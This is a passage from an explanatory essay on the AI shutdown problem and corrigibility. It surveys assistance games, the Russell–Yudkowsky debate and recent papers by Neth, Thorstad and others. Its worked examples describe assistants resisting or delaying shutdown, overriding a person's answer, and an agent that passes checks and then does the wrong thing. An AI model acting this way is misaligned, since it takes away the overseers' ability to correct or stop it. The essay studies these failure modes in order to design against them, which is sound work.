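The earlier theorems about obedience don't cover this robot because they assume that it has the right credences given its evidence. Checking the robot's predictions against the person's orders for a while, as Milli and colleagues proposed, doesn't always help either. Carey describes a system that mistakes two acts for one and always carries out the worse one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

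Carey invented the example's probabilities and rewards, so it shows that an error can stop an agent from deferring, but not how often this would happen. It also shows that more uncertainty about θ does not protect against a mistake elsewhere in the program. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a design that gives the rest of the system no incentive to remove it.

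*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant that has learned what a person wants will obey her shutdown requests, under conditions that include her never making one needlessly. Losing its uncertainty is therefore harmless if the assistant has learned the right thing and the person makes no mistakes.

### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-authored the papers that introduced assistance games and the off-switch game. The review *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* found no answer in his book *Human Compatible* to the argument, but he gave one in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His answer appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.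 The agent will ask which colour they like, but it won't let them switch it off, because it is certain about the paperclips.

Stuart Russell objects that such an agent would have to start with a prior that gives every other goal a probability of zero. He says a sensible designer would begin with a weak prior that covers many possible utility functions. The agent would then act cautiously, ask permission and observe more while its credences converged. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it expects that more evidence won't be worth gathering. He says this can happen long before the agent is certain, and the agent can predict that it will.

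The objection works against the paperclip example but not in general. The coffee robot's candidates included the right utility function, but it still became almost certain of the wrong one because it misread the person's requests. A broad prior over utility functions protects against this only if the agent also considers more than one model of the person.

Stuart Russell also argues that the agent doesn't need to be exactly right. Suppose the true utility function isn't on its list, but pursuing one that is would still give people 99.9% of what they could have had. They would probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. In the field example, Alice gains from the assistant's resistance as long as the result is worth more than 70 to her, which leaves plenty of room for error. But the 0.1% measures how much people lose, not the size of the mistake in the learning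 rule that causes the loss. Hong and Bhatia show that a small mistake of the wrong kind can have a very large effect, though they also give conditions under which it can't.

His third reply applies the off-switch game to learning itself. Staying on to observe people is itself an action, so unless the agent is sure that staying on is harmless, it should propose it and let people decide. Suppose Alice's assistant asks whether it may stay on. If she is rational and understands how well it will do, asking loses nothing. If she mistakenly refuses with probability e, asking and obeying her answer is worth 90 − 20e, which is less than the 90 it gets by staying on regardless. The reply therefore works only if the assistant thinks she might be right to refuse.

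### Where the two sides part

Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky both accept that a rule for learning people's values could be much simpler than a full description of those values. Russell compares this to writing down an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule would be progress, and that the right one would produce an agent that does what people want. But he says the agent still wouldn't let people switch it off, and that if the programmers had left out a line, it wouldn't let them add the line.

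Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone can find a good enough rule. Yudkowsky thinks that every rule anyone can currently state would lead to an average utility function whose pursuit would destroy everything people value. This is a much stronger claim than that the rule would contain errors, and he doesn't prove it in the exchange. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's argument works unless the agent could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's works.

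Christiano has suggested a middle position after talking to Stuart Russell. As he understood Russell, research on human psychology might keep pace with AI, so people could always have a model good enough for the agents they were building, if never a perfect one. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a temporary measure. But it requires people to replace old models with better ones, and an agent that judges the replacement by its old model may resist. The plan therefore works best if each agent is too weak to resist, or if some other mechanism makes it accept the change.

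### What work since 2025 has added

Recent papers have made the conditions for deference clearer, but none supplies a learning rule that both sides would trust. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) distinguishes listening to a person from deferring to her. For example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and letting her decide has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without deferring. It would still be willing to hear her answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

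Whether an assistant defers therefore depends on its prior, and Neth argues that the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. This supports Christiano's view, but the support depends on that assumption, and Stuart Russell's square-root comparison suggests that a prior could be easier to specify.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents whose actions would be catastrophic are less likely to resist shutdown than people have claimed. A request to shut down is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues. An agent that cares about people's preferences may also object to defying a request, whatever the consequences. Anyone who predicts resistance has to assume that the agent will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even when they state it emphatically.

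We can test the point about evidence with the field example. Suppose the assistant has 1% credence that it has a hidden fault that would make it ruin the field, an outcome worth −100. Alice would reach for the switch 95% of the time if there were a fault and 1% of the time otherwise. Before she moves, staying on is worth about 88. When she reaches for the switch, the assistant's credence in a fault rises to 49% and the value of staying on falls to about −3, so it should switch off. If its initial credence in a fault had been zero, nothing she did would change its plan.

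This supports Thorstad, but the original problem returns if the assistant can investigate. Suppose it could find out whether it had the fault, and switch off only if it did. That plan is worth 0.51 × 90 + 0.49 × 70, or about 80, so the assistant would delay complying with Alice while it checked, as long as checking reduced that value by less than 10. It has a reason to comply immediately only if it thinks it couldn't find the fault by itself.

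Arbital had already identified this as the hard part. The agent would have to believe that its own reasoning leads to the wrong answer even after it takes people's warning into account. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Arbital offers the comparison only as a direction for research.

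*The Veto Variable* (2026) still holds that uncertainty leads an agent to defer only if the uncertainty is calibrated and the person's interventions are sufficiently rational, and it cites Carey's result as a reason for doubt. Other researchers have looked for methods that don't depend on uncertainty about the objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts with an agent that can reject any update to its goal at no cost. The agent then chooses the actions that would be best if it were going to reject updates, but doesn't actually reject them. Alice's assistant would therefore plan as if nobody could change its goal, so it would have no reason to try to stop her from changing it. This method works for any goal, including one that a faulty learning procedure produced.

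Such methods can make agents less effective. Thorstad examines one that trains agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, which is related to the proposals based on incomplete preferences. In a simple game, an agent trained this way chooses at random between finishing early and pressing a button that would give it time to collect more coins, however many coins are at stake. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent is to have learned the wrong objective, which Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about.
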